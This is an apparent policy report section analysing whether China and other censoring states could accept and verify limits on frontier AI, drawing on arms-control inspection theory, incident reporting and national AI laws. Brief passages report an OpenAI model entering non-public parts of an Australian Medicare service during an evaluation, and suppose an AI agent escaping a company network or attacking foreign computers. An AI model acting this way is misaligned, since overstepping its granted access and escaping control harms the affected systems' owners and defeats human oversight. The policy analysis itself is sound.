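The best argument that China could accept limits on building more powerful AI starts with Gao's statement in Hong Kong that restrictions should apply only to systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. A ban on such systems would be a narrow capability limit. It would also overlap with what Amodei wants, since an AI that fully takes over its own improvement could easily end up doing both. Gao and Amodei might therefore agree about the systems they fear most, even though they disagree about slowing AI in general.

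Chinese scientists have supported such a limit before. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other leading Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" in AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xi's statement in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control is consistent with this limit, and a party that fears losing power has as much reason as anyone to want humans to keep that control.

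The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described would also be a sensible way to begin. Governments have to agree on which systems are dangerous before they can ban them, and they need records of what has gone wrong to set a sensible threshold. Washington could meet the account's demand that China take a full part in the discussions without giving up much.

It is doubtful that any of this will lead to a limit. A government can find definitions and incident reports useful without ever intending to accept a limit, and talks about them can go on for years. Nobody with authority in Beijing has said which concessions would be enough for China to accept one. The United States has not made an offer either, and its leaders want to keep the chip controls that China objects to most.

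Gao's exception may also be too narrow to work. Faisal reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it. If he is right, a rule against systems that change their own goals would often apply only after a company had built one. To prevent that, regulators would have to restrict models that might become dangerous, and those are the ordinary frontier models whose development Gao wants to protect.

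China therefore seems unlikely to accept a general slowdown while the chip controls remain. A shared ban on AI that improves itself without human approval is more plausible, because some Chinese experts already favour it and China would give up less. If the United States formally offered a limit that bound both countries equally, along with some relief from chip controls, China's response would be the clearest test of whether it objects to slowing down at all or only to slowing down while it is behind.

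## How does secrecy affect inspection, incident reporting and public pressure?

If China and the United States agreed on a limit, each would need a way to check on the other, and a government that hides its own conduct has more to lose from foreign inspection. The same secrecy delays news of accidents and silences people who might otherwise campaign for or against AI rules.

### Why rivals seldom allow inspection

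Rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though limits save both sides money. Inspectors could catch cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections also reveal other military secrets. Someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret while another watches. For a deal to hold, inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it. But they must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by using the information to attack or build up its own arms than by keeping the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

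Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, inspection deters cheating if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat stands to lose, *G* is the cheat's gain from getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and *τ* must be at least 0.44. If the weapon is more powerful and G = 100, *τ* must be at least 0.89. If the inspected state can't safely allow inspection that raises *τ* above 0.6, the two states can agree to ban the weaker weapon but not the more powerful one. A secret training run that gave one country a decisive lead in AI would be more like the powerful weapon, so a capability limit would need very thorough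 inspection.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press. In a country with free newspapers and privately owned facilities, foreigners already know much of what an inspector would find. An inspector in a secretive state might discover how corrupt the officials are or how divided the army is, and the government's enemies at home as well as abroad could use that knowledge. If this lowered the safe level from 0.6 to 0.4, the state couldn't accept a ban on even the weaker weapon. Closed states are also harder to watch from a distance, so inspectors have to provide more of the proof.

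A ruler may obstruct inspections to protect secrets about his own security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons. If China turned inspectors away from an AI laboratory, its refusal would also be poor evidence that the laboratory was breaking a limit.

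### What an inspector would need to see in a data centre

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included an inspection method that protected most secrets. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage and came from the same factory. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman describes CargoScan, a scanner that American experts designed for the factory's exit. It used radiation to measure the second stage, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening the canisters. But the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

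A sealed meter in a data centre could help inspectors check compliance with a limit on AI training while revealing little that the Party wants to hide. Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Fifty thousand chips, each doing 500 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that limit in about 46 days. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the building held and how long they had worked together on one job, but they wouldn't need to see the training data, the list of forbidden subjects or the names of customers. The meter could report only the totals, though it would have to resist tampering by a government that controlled the building.

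AI is harder to inspect than missiles because chips have so many uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. The chips used to train a model can also be used to answer customers' questions or search police video. Inspectors may need to look more closely at the work itself to tell these uses apart, and some of that work may belong to the security services. The great powers had the same trouble with aircraft between the world wars, when a factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Their most successful treaties covered only large warships, which took years to build and were easy for foreign spies to count.

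Satellites can see the biggest data centres being built, as they can with warships, so rivals could check a limit on construction without entering anyone's territory, provided that nobody spread the chips across many small sites. But such a limit would hold back every use of AI, including commercial ones, so a government would give up more by accepting it than by accepting a cap on training runs.

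Testing a finished model could reveal even more. A foreign tester who asks a model to break into a computer system learns how well it can do this, and might pick up a usable method. A thorough tester would also want to test the model without its filters, since users might find a way around them, and could then see its unfiltered answers about the Party.

Governments can limit what they reveal by sharing their testing methods but not the results. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), thinks cooperation might begin with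 technical information that isn't sensitive. Such exchanges are easy to accept partly because they don't let either country verify what the other is doing.

China has accepted foreign inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. Many of those sites are ordinary chemical plants, and the convention has procedures for protecting secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, a government that censors information will evidently accept foreign inspectors when they can learn little beyond what they came to check.

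### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

The Soviet Union is a good test of whether a state must open up at home before it can let inspectors in. For three decades it mostly refused them. It rejected a 1955 American proposal for observation flights and, in talks on banning nuclear tests, called compulsory inspections espionage. It did accept inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had few secrets to protect. American analysts concluded in 1963 that Soviet leaders mainly feared revealing military targets, but also objected to having an independent authority on their soil. Satellites made some agreements possible without inspectors. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited missile silos and submarines, which each side could count from space.

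Satellites couldn't reliably count Soviet SS-20 missiles, which moved on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and any place. Soviet negotiators refused, and American officials slowly realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. It would have exposed stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors, who could in theory have demanded to see even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

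By 1987 the Americans had settled for permanent monitoring at a single Soviet missile factory and more limited visits elsewhere. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what their secrecy was protecting. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

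Secrecy had protected the country from the Americans, but it had also let the generals hide what they were doing from their own leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In this version of the dictator's dilemma, foreign inspectors did part of the job of a free press by giving Gorbachev a way to find out what his army and arms factories were doing.

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in August 1986, when it was still a one-party state with a censored press. Glasnost, the policy of greater openness at home, had barely begun, and formal censorship lasted until 1990, so glasnost probably didn't cause the change by itself. But the same leaders favoured both glasnost and inspections for much the same reason, having come to think that concealment protected failing institutions.

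Another explanation, from Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, is that political upheaval makes rivals less sure of each other. A government that thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat won't bother with a deal. If that estimate falls to 50%, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with strict inspection. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, and in September 1987 American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. On this view, doubt made intrusive inspection acceptable without either side having to trust the other first.

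China's leaders have reasons not to follow Gorbachev. The Soviet state collapsed four years after the INF treaty, and the Party has long blamed the collapse partly on the loss of ideological control. Xi Jinping also has the Party's own anti-corruption inspectors to expose bad officials, so he has less use for foreign inspectors. The Soviet change did not last, either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes the INF treaty as abandoned and notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a later nuclear treaty.

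Controlling the press makes inspection more dangerous to a government, but open societies refuse inspection too. In the 1990s the United States passed up a chance to have routine inspections of Russian biological facilities, primarily to protect its own biodefence programme.

### Why bad news reaches the capital late

Incident reports are a much weaker check than inspections. Even a willing government can report only the incidents it knows about, and lower-level Chinese officials have often had good reason to keep quiet about them.

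The first known cases of SARS, a deadly pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Investigators wrote a report on the disease in January 2003, but few doctors saw the report because Chinese rules treated outbreaks as state secrets until the health ministry announced them. The World Health Organization received its first official figures in February. On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. A retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, then wrote to broadcasters that a single military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

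A local official who reports an outbreak faces blame and economic damage straight away. If he waits, the outbreak may fade and his superiors may never hear of it, particularly when censors keep it out of the newspapers. After SARS, the Chinese government tried to bypass local officials with a computer system that let hospitals report directly to Beijing.

The system failed in the first weeks of Covid-19 because hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who held cases back. On 3 January 2020 police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. The city reported no new infections for most of the next two weeks, while the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings. On 20 January officials publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later they sealed off the city. The mayor later said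 on television that he had needed authorisation to disclose information.

Local and national officials in China were both to blame for the delay in warning the public about COVID-19. On 14 January 2020, six days before the public warning, the head of the National Health Commission privately called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents that journalists later obtained.

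Governments that censor information sometimes still report incidents quickly. When a new strain of bird flu infected people in eastern China in early 2013, the Chinese government told the WHO and shared the virus's genetic sequence at the end of March, about six weeks after the first known patient fell ill. Foreign scientists praised the government's openness.

Secrecy about an accident is sometimes pointless because outsiders can detect the accident themselves. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. That August, Soviet scientists gave international experts a fairly frank account, though they played down the reactor's design faults. In September, the Soviet Union and China signed a convention requiring governments to report such accidents promptly.

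Democracies and their companies also hide accidents. After a fire in a British reactor at Windscale in 1957, the prime minister suppressed the full official report, which stayed secret for three decades. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Chinese developers are hardly more open. Concordia, which studies AI safety in China, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

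The wish to hide an accident is common everywhere, but hiding one for long is harder where reporters, courts and opposition politicians can investigate. In 2003, the doctor Jiang Yanyong revealed that Chinese officials were underreporting SARS cases in Beijing, but a government can't count on having someone like him in every hospital or AI company.

### An alert channel without a published threshold

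The AI incident channel that Xi and Donald Trump agreed on in September would link Washington and Beijing. But in 2003 and 2020, news of SARS and COVID-19 was held up on its way to Beijing or soon after it arrived. The channel won't help if an engineer's warning never leaves the company or the city. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. This may get news to the regulator sooner, but hospitals in Wuhan also had a duty to report, and it didn't prevent the delay in 2020.

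*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, which incidents the two countries would report or what either should do after an alert. It adds that Bessent gave no starting date. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but officials and company staff can't follow a reporting threshold they haven't seen. A vague threshold also helps anyone who would prefer to stay silent, because it is easier to dispute whether something was "a serious incident" than whether "an AI agent entered an outside network without permission."

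Secrecy also makes a lack of incident reports less reassuring. Suppose a serious incident happens in 10% of months. If a government reports nine out of ten incidents, there is about a 1% chance that one happened in a month without a report. If it reports three out of ten, the chance is about 7%, and the other government would have to keep relying on its spies. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

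The channel should work best for incidents that cross borders. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked American computers, the victims would notice, much as the Swedes noticed Chernobyl, and Beijing would benefit from quickly explaining that it was an accident. An escape that stayed inside a Chinese company's network would be easier to hide, even though early warning of it might be more useful to other developers.

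Experience with other channels is somewhat encouraging. Ruhl (2024) had already proposed something similar in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, and Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying features of the two armed forces' existing talks on safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Regular meetings would also let each government ask about events the other hadn't reported. The publicity around the September talks was less encouraging. Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), while Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI.

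### What happens without organised opposition

Secrecy and censorship also affect who can demand rules. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that AI meets little visible opposition in China because the state has suppressed the people who would organise it. Since 2012 it has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. In the United States, parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and environmental groups fight new data centres.

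Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm at face value, since people in China rarely get to read the case against official policy. Her caution is sensible, but some of the enthusiasm is probably real. People in developing countries generally like AI more than people in rich countries do, including in developing countries with a freer press than China's.

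China's censors allow some complaints about AI. People can discuss scams and lost jobs, and the press widely covered a court ruling that a company had broken the law by dismissing a worker because AI had taken his job. But censors have removed articles in which writers asked the government to allow foreign AI tools or wondered whether China was becoming an "AI island". Those writers wanted fewer restrictions, so the censors were protecting official policy rather than AI.

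The lack of opposition makes rules easier to impose. Chinese executives don't fight regulators in public, and they have seen what can happen to those who seem too independent. While investigating Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country, and they eventually blocked the deal. But companies can still bargain in private, as they did over the draft chatbot rules in 2023. Ordinary users have no comparable way to influence the rules, so censorship weakens the public's influence much more than industry's.

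Secrecy also removes public demand for rules the state hasn't thought of or doesn't want. When journalists had room to investigate, a magazine exposé won protections for food-delivery riders. Officials can act without such pressure, as they did on AI companions, but then they choose which harms to address. Losing that pressure may matter less than expected for limits on AI capabilities, since the US government refused to slow AI down even though most Americans in a September poll favoured doing so. In China, though, a campaign for a pause could hardly even measure its public support.

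Wang expects Beijing to enter negotiations with a more unified position than Washington. This makes China's leaders freer both to accept a limit and to break it, since they would face little organised opposition at home. Other governments know this, which gives them another reason to insist on verification.

### Limits on the state's own use of AI

The lack of public opposition matters most when the state itself uses AI. Chinese citizens have been able to challenge a business's use of facial recognition in court, but they have had much less chance of stopping the police from buying more cameras. In 2019 a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a safari park in Hangzhou for making visitors scan their faces, and he won an order to delete his data. The same year Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. When she later warned that a proposed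 national internet identity system would greatly expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

Wang adds that surveillance hinders campaigns against it, because campaigners have to find one another and meet, and the cameras make both more visible. Such campaigns will probably get harder to organise as AI improves surveillance.

Xi has apparently accepted one limit on the state's own use of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Xi and Trump had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would bind the Chinese army, whereas the chatbot rules bind only companies and users. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list drawn up by software. Checking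 compliance would require watching officers work inside a command post, which satellites can't do and neither army is likely to let a foreigner do. In the United States, members of Congress and reporters could at least ask whether the armed forces were keeping the promise, while in China anyone outside the leadership who asked that publicly would be taking a serious risk.

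## Do other governments that censor make the same choices?

Comparing China with Russia, Vietnam, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Turkey provides a rough check on whether its choices about AI come from censorship or from something else, such as its size or its rivalry with the United States. These five countries all restrict political speech, but they differ in how severely they restrict it and in what they hope to gain from AI. Each can suppress AI-generated political content, some through general censorship laws and others through rules written for AI. None is known to have accepted a limit on how powerful AI may become, so on that point they resemble the United States as much as China.

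Freedom House rates the internet as "not free" in all five countries. In its recent surveys, Iran has scored close to China, at the bottom of the ranking. Russia and Vietnam have scored somewhat higher, and the UAE and Turkey higher still.

### New AI laws in Russia and Vietnam

Russia's parliament passed a framework law on AI on 8 July 2026, and Vladimir Putin signed it later that month. The State Duma's announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), gives the law's purpose as creating the conditions for Russian AI to develop as a priority. The law creates two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". Their developers must process data inside Russia and involve Russian companies, and in return they get state support, including help with access to training data.

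Both kinds of model must also conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values", as Goncharuk (2026) reports in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*. A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, including patriotism, strong families, mercy and historical memory. It seems hard to test a model for mercy, so officials will have a lot of discretion.

Russia's rule resembles China's requirement to uphold "core socialist values", but it covers much less. China's rule applies to every chatbot offered to the public. Russia's applies only to models whose developers want one of the two labels, according to *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026), a summary on the Russian programming forum Linux.org.ru. A developer who can do without the label and the support can apparently skip the check.

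Russia also backed away from a ban on foreign models. Kodachigov reported in June that the final draft of the law let businesses choose their own technology (*В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей*, 2026). The government will decide which sensitive systems must use Russian models. Foreign models already used in such systems can stay until 2032 if their data remain in Russia. The law also allows open foreign components in a "national" model, so a Russian company could probably adapt a Chinese open-weight model and apply for the label.

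Chinese officials had softened their draft chatbot rules in 2023 for a similar reason, to avoid hurting their economy. But China's concessions protected domestic developers, while Russia's protected domestic users of foreign technology, probably because Russian companies can't yet replace it. A government that censors heavily can still give up some control over foreign AI if it needs the technology enough.

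The Russian law doesn't limit how capable AI models can be. It covers models with at least a billion parameters, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). That threshold only determines which models the law applies to, and it is low, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The president can also set separate rules for AI used in defence, state security, policing, diplomacy and public administration. Those rules could be stricter, but the president could loosen them without anyone else's approval.

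Vietnam is a one-party communist state like China, but its AI law is broader than any single Chinese one. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia, in March 2026. It consists largely of duties for developers, which Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)* (2026) summarises as risk-based management, transparency and human supervision. This approach resembles the European Union's more than China's. A later decree lists 46 "high-risk" systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

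The opening articles of Vietnam's AI law, printed in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026), apply to foreign organisations as well as Vietnamese ones. They exempt AI that exclusively serves defence, security or cryptography, so the police and army can avoid the law much as they avoid China's. They also require human control over "all decisions and actions" of AI systems. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out an agent that books a flight without asking at every step. As with the Chinese draft's requirement for true and accurate answers, its meaning will depend on what officials decide to enforce. Vietnam has no frontier developer whose plans the requirement would disrupt.

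Vietnam's clearest content rule is in a different law, the new Law on Data Security, which prohibits using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). A democracy might use similar words to ban foreign bot networks, but in Vietnam the Party decides what threatens public order, so the rule could also cover a dissident who uses a chatbot to write leaflets.

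### Iran and the UAE

Iran censors more harshly than Russia or Vietnam, yet its new AI law seems to have little to do with censorship. In September 2026 the speaker of parliament sent the president a 12-article law on developing AI. The law creates a National AI Organisation, which the president supervises, to organise and develop the field, according to Al-Alam's *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster.

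The Iranian parliament was also working on information control in the same weeks, but through other bills. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* describes a draft to intensify online censorship and limit internet access, which critics compared to an earlier bill that lawmakers had abandoned after an outcry. Euronews' *Iran parliament criminalises interviews with 'hostile' foreign media* (2026) reports that parliament voted in October to make such interviews a crime. The authorities had also cut off internet access in nearly the whole country for about a week during protests in November 2019. A government that can cut off internet access and punish people for what they say has less need for rules on chatbots.

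Iran also has fewer chatbots to regulate, partly because OpenAI, an American company, left Iran, Russia and China off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT. The absence of a foreign chatbot from a country is therefore poor evidence of what the government chose, unless the company wanted to operate there.

Abroad, Iran speaks in favour of limits on AI. Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of 'invisible dictatorship'* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Iran also raised concerns about AI in warfare. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that year, so it had reason to fear AI in other countries' hands. Iran also became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither step required Iran to give up an AI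 system it had or could soon build.

The UAE censors less than Iran and has far larger plans for AI. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon, and the government has welcomed American AI companies. Emirati law already punishes people for spreading rumours online, whether or not they used AI. In September 2025 the media regulator also banned using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval.

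On 8 December 2026, the UAE announced a decree-law on the use of AI by federal government bodies, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026). Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, describes it as balancing innovation with transparency, cybersecurity and individual rights. This law is an exception, since China's main chatbot rules don't cover the state's own systems and Vietnam's law exempts the security services. Its value depends on whether it covers the police and intelligence agencies, and on who can complain if they break it. A law that only made civilian agencies such as the land registry explain their software would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that a ruler had accepted limits on surveillance.

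### Turkey's case against Grok

In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of the output of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Some of Grok's replies to Turkish users had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation that cited about 50 posts. Many people described the block as Turkey's first such restriction on an AI tool.

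The opposition can win elections in Turkey, and it won most of the big cities in the 2024 local elections. But insulting the president is a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. A Turkish court didn't need an AI law because it could apply the existing rules on insult and public order.

The usual censorship methods worked here because Grok replied in public posts, which a court could list and a platform could hide. Prosecutors would not have found the same insult in a private chat. The court also targeted the posts rather than the model, so it did not require the company to test or retrain anything. China's rules would have made the company responsible before anyone used the model.

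### The governments side by side

The table orders the censoring governments roughly from most to least restrictive and adds the United States for contrast.

| Government | Content rules | Developer duties | Capability limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Detailed political rules for all public chatbots | Testing, registration, labelling | None; rejected an American call to slow down | Inspection by its own regulators only |
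| Iran | Mainly general censorship of the media and internet | New agency to organise the field | None known | None known for AI |
| Russia | Values check for "sovereign" and "national" models | Local data processing for those models | None; opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons | None known for AI |
| Vietnam | Ban on AI manipulation that threatens security or public order | Risk-based duties, with 46 high-risk systems listed | None known | None known for AI |
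| UAE | General rules on rumours and media, plus limits on AI depictions | Rules for federal bodies that use AI | None known | Some American security conditions |
| Turkey | Insult and public-order laws, applied to Grok | Not part of the Grok case | None known | None known for AI |
| United States | Some state laws, for instance on political deepfakes | Mostly voluntary at federal level | None; refused a general slowdown | Outside evaluators, under a voluntary accord |

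Stricter censors don't reliably write more content rules for AI. China has the most, but Iran, which is nearly as strict, seems to rely on its general controls, and Turkey took direct action against a chatbot despite being the least restrictive of the six. The size of a country's AI industry predicts whether it writes such rules at least as well as the strictness of its censorship does. A government has much more reason to write rules for chatbot companies when the country has hundreds of these companies, as China does, than when most people reach AI through a foreign website that the state can block.

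A count of AI rules also misses control that governments get without asking for it. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a study of how often chatbots refuse to write flyers and poems criticising different governments. The study suggests that products built on major language models may be spreading some governments' restrictions by accident. If so, foreign chatbots may already apply some of a censoring state's restrictions even if it has no AI law, which would give it less reason to write one.

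### How the democracies compare

Democracies also restrict AI content, but their restrictions extend much less into politics. The best-known comparison is the ranking in *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. It assesses six jurisdictions' laws and public policies on AI-generated content against international human rights law. Country specialists examined general protections for speech, AI-specific rules, and the treatment of defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections and copyright. They also considered measures that help people express themselves or find information, such as teaching AI literacy. Each jurisdiction receives a percentage score, with higher scores meaning stronger protection for speech.

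The United States scored 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The 46.5-point gap between China and India is wider than the gap between India and the United States. China's rules differ in kind because they extend to how the model is made, as Chen (2025) argues in the chapter on China.

South Korea is an open country, but it also restricts AI-generated content considerably, for its own reasons. It applies strict defamation law to AI output and bans deepfakes in election campaigning before polling day, according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025). India has no dedicated AI law but scored even lower because its officials have wide discretion over what counts as harmful. In Lawfare, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call the leading democracies' commitment to free expression "uneven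 and increasingly uncertain".

A country can score well by having few rules, so the score doesn't measure how willing a government is to regulate AI. The EU scored lower partly because of its vague provisions on "systemic risk", which place duties on developers that someone worried about dangerous AI might want to keep. The researchers' objection is fair, since a company facing fines for an undefined risk may remove lawful speech to be safe, but it means that a stricter safety law could lower a country's score.

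The countries at the top and bottom of the ranking both declined to slow AI development in 2026, so a government's rank would not have helped predict its answer. The ranking also doesn't cover Russia, Vietnam, Iran, the UAE or Turkey, because the researchers chose their six countries partly for strength in AI.

### Rules that would bind the state

A UN conference in November 2026 allows a fairer comparison, because censoring and open governments faced the same question at the same time. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Such rules wouldn't limit how developers train AI models, but they resemble a capability limit because they would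 deny armies a power that a rival might have.

Fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the American and Russian governments as major arms producers.

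Russia did most of the visible blocking. It delayed the start of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). After an all-night session, it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). All 128 parties had to agree, so the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the *Guardian* as saying that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

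According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war. Because Russia was willing to block the stronger text, the United States didn't have to show whether it would have blocked it alone.

Censorship explains little of this. Russia, which jails people for criticising its war, took the same side as a country with one of the world's freest presses, against most of the others. A simpler explanation is that both have large armed forces and expect to use such weapons. Information control may have mattered more in the argument over observers, because a government used to secrecy has its own reasons to exclude campaigners. But that dispute was about who could follow the talks, and Russia would probably have opposed a treaty whoever was watching.

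A government's willingness to accept inspection also seems to depend heavily on what it gets in return. In 2015 Iran accepted unusually intrusive inspections of its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Iran censored its press severely throughout, so censorship can't account for the change. The reward had shrunk, and Iranian leaders had a much stronger reason to fear that what inspectors learned would help the next attack, the danger that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

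The UAE has made a smaller bargain over AI itself. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under a binding security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. G42 had already promised to phase out Chinese hardware. In 2025 the UAE undertook to align its security rules with those of the US to stop American chips from being diverted. The UAE accepted these conditions to get more computing power, and they don't include verification of a limit on capability. The deal does show that a censoring government will let foreigners set terms inside its AI industry if they control something it badly wants. China has less need for such a deal because it makes its own chips and models, though it could still bargain for looser US export controls.

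### Why six cases settle so little

Only one of the six censoring governments has companies building models near the frontier. The other five would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on training anything stronger than today's best systems. Iran's warnings about military AI and Vietnam's principle of human control may be sincere, but we can't infer from them what either government would do if it had a leading AI laboratory.

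Censorship also comes with other features of autocracy. China and Vietnam share a ruling communist party, courts that answer to it and a powerful security service. If both write strict AI rules, the cause could be censorship or any of these features. To isolate the effect of censorship, researchers would need a government that censors heavily but has independent courts, or an autocracy with a free press, and no such country is a serious AI power.

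Six cases are also too few to settle the question. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of accepting a capability limit in a given period. All six would then decline about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If censorship doubled each government's chance of accepting to 20%, all six would decline about 26% of the time, and if it halved that chance to 5%, about 74% of the time. Six refusals therefore slightly favor the view that censorship discourages governments from accepting limits, but they are compatible with the opposite view. The actual evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because nobody has formally offered most of these governments a limit to refuse, and because governments copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Russian officials, for example, could read China's chatbot rules before they wrote their own.

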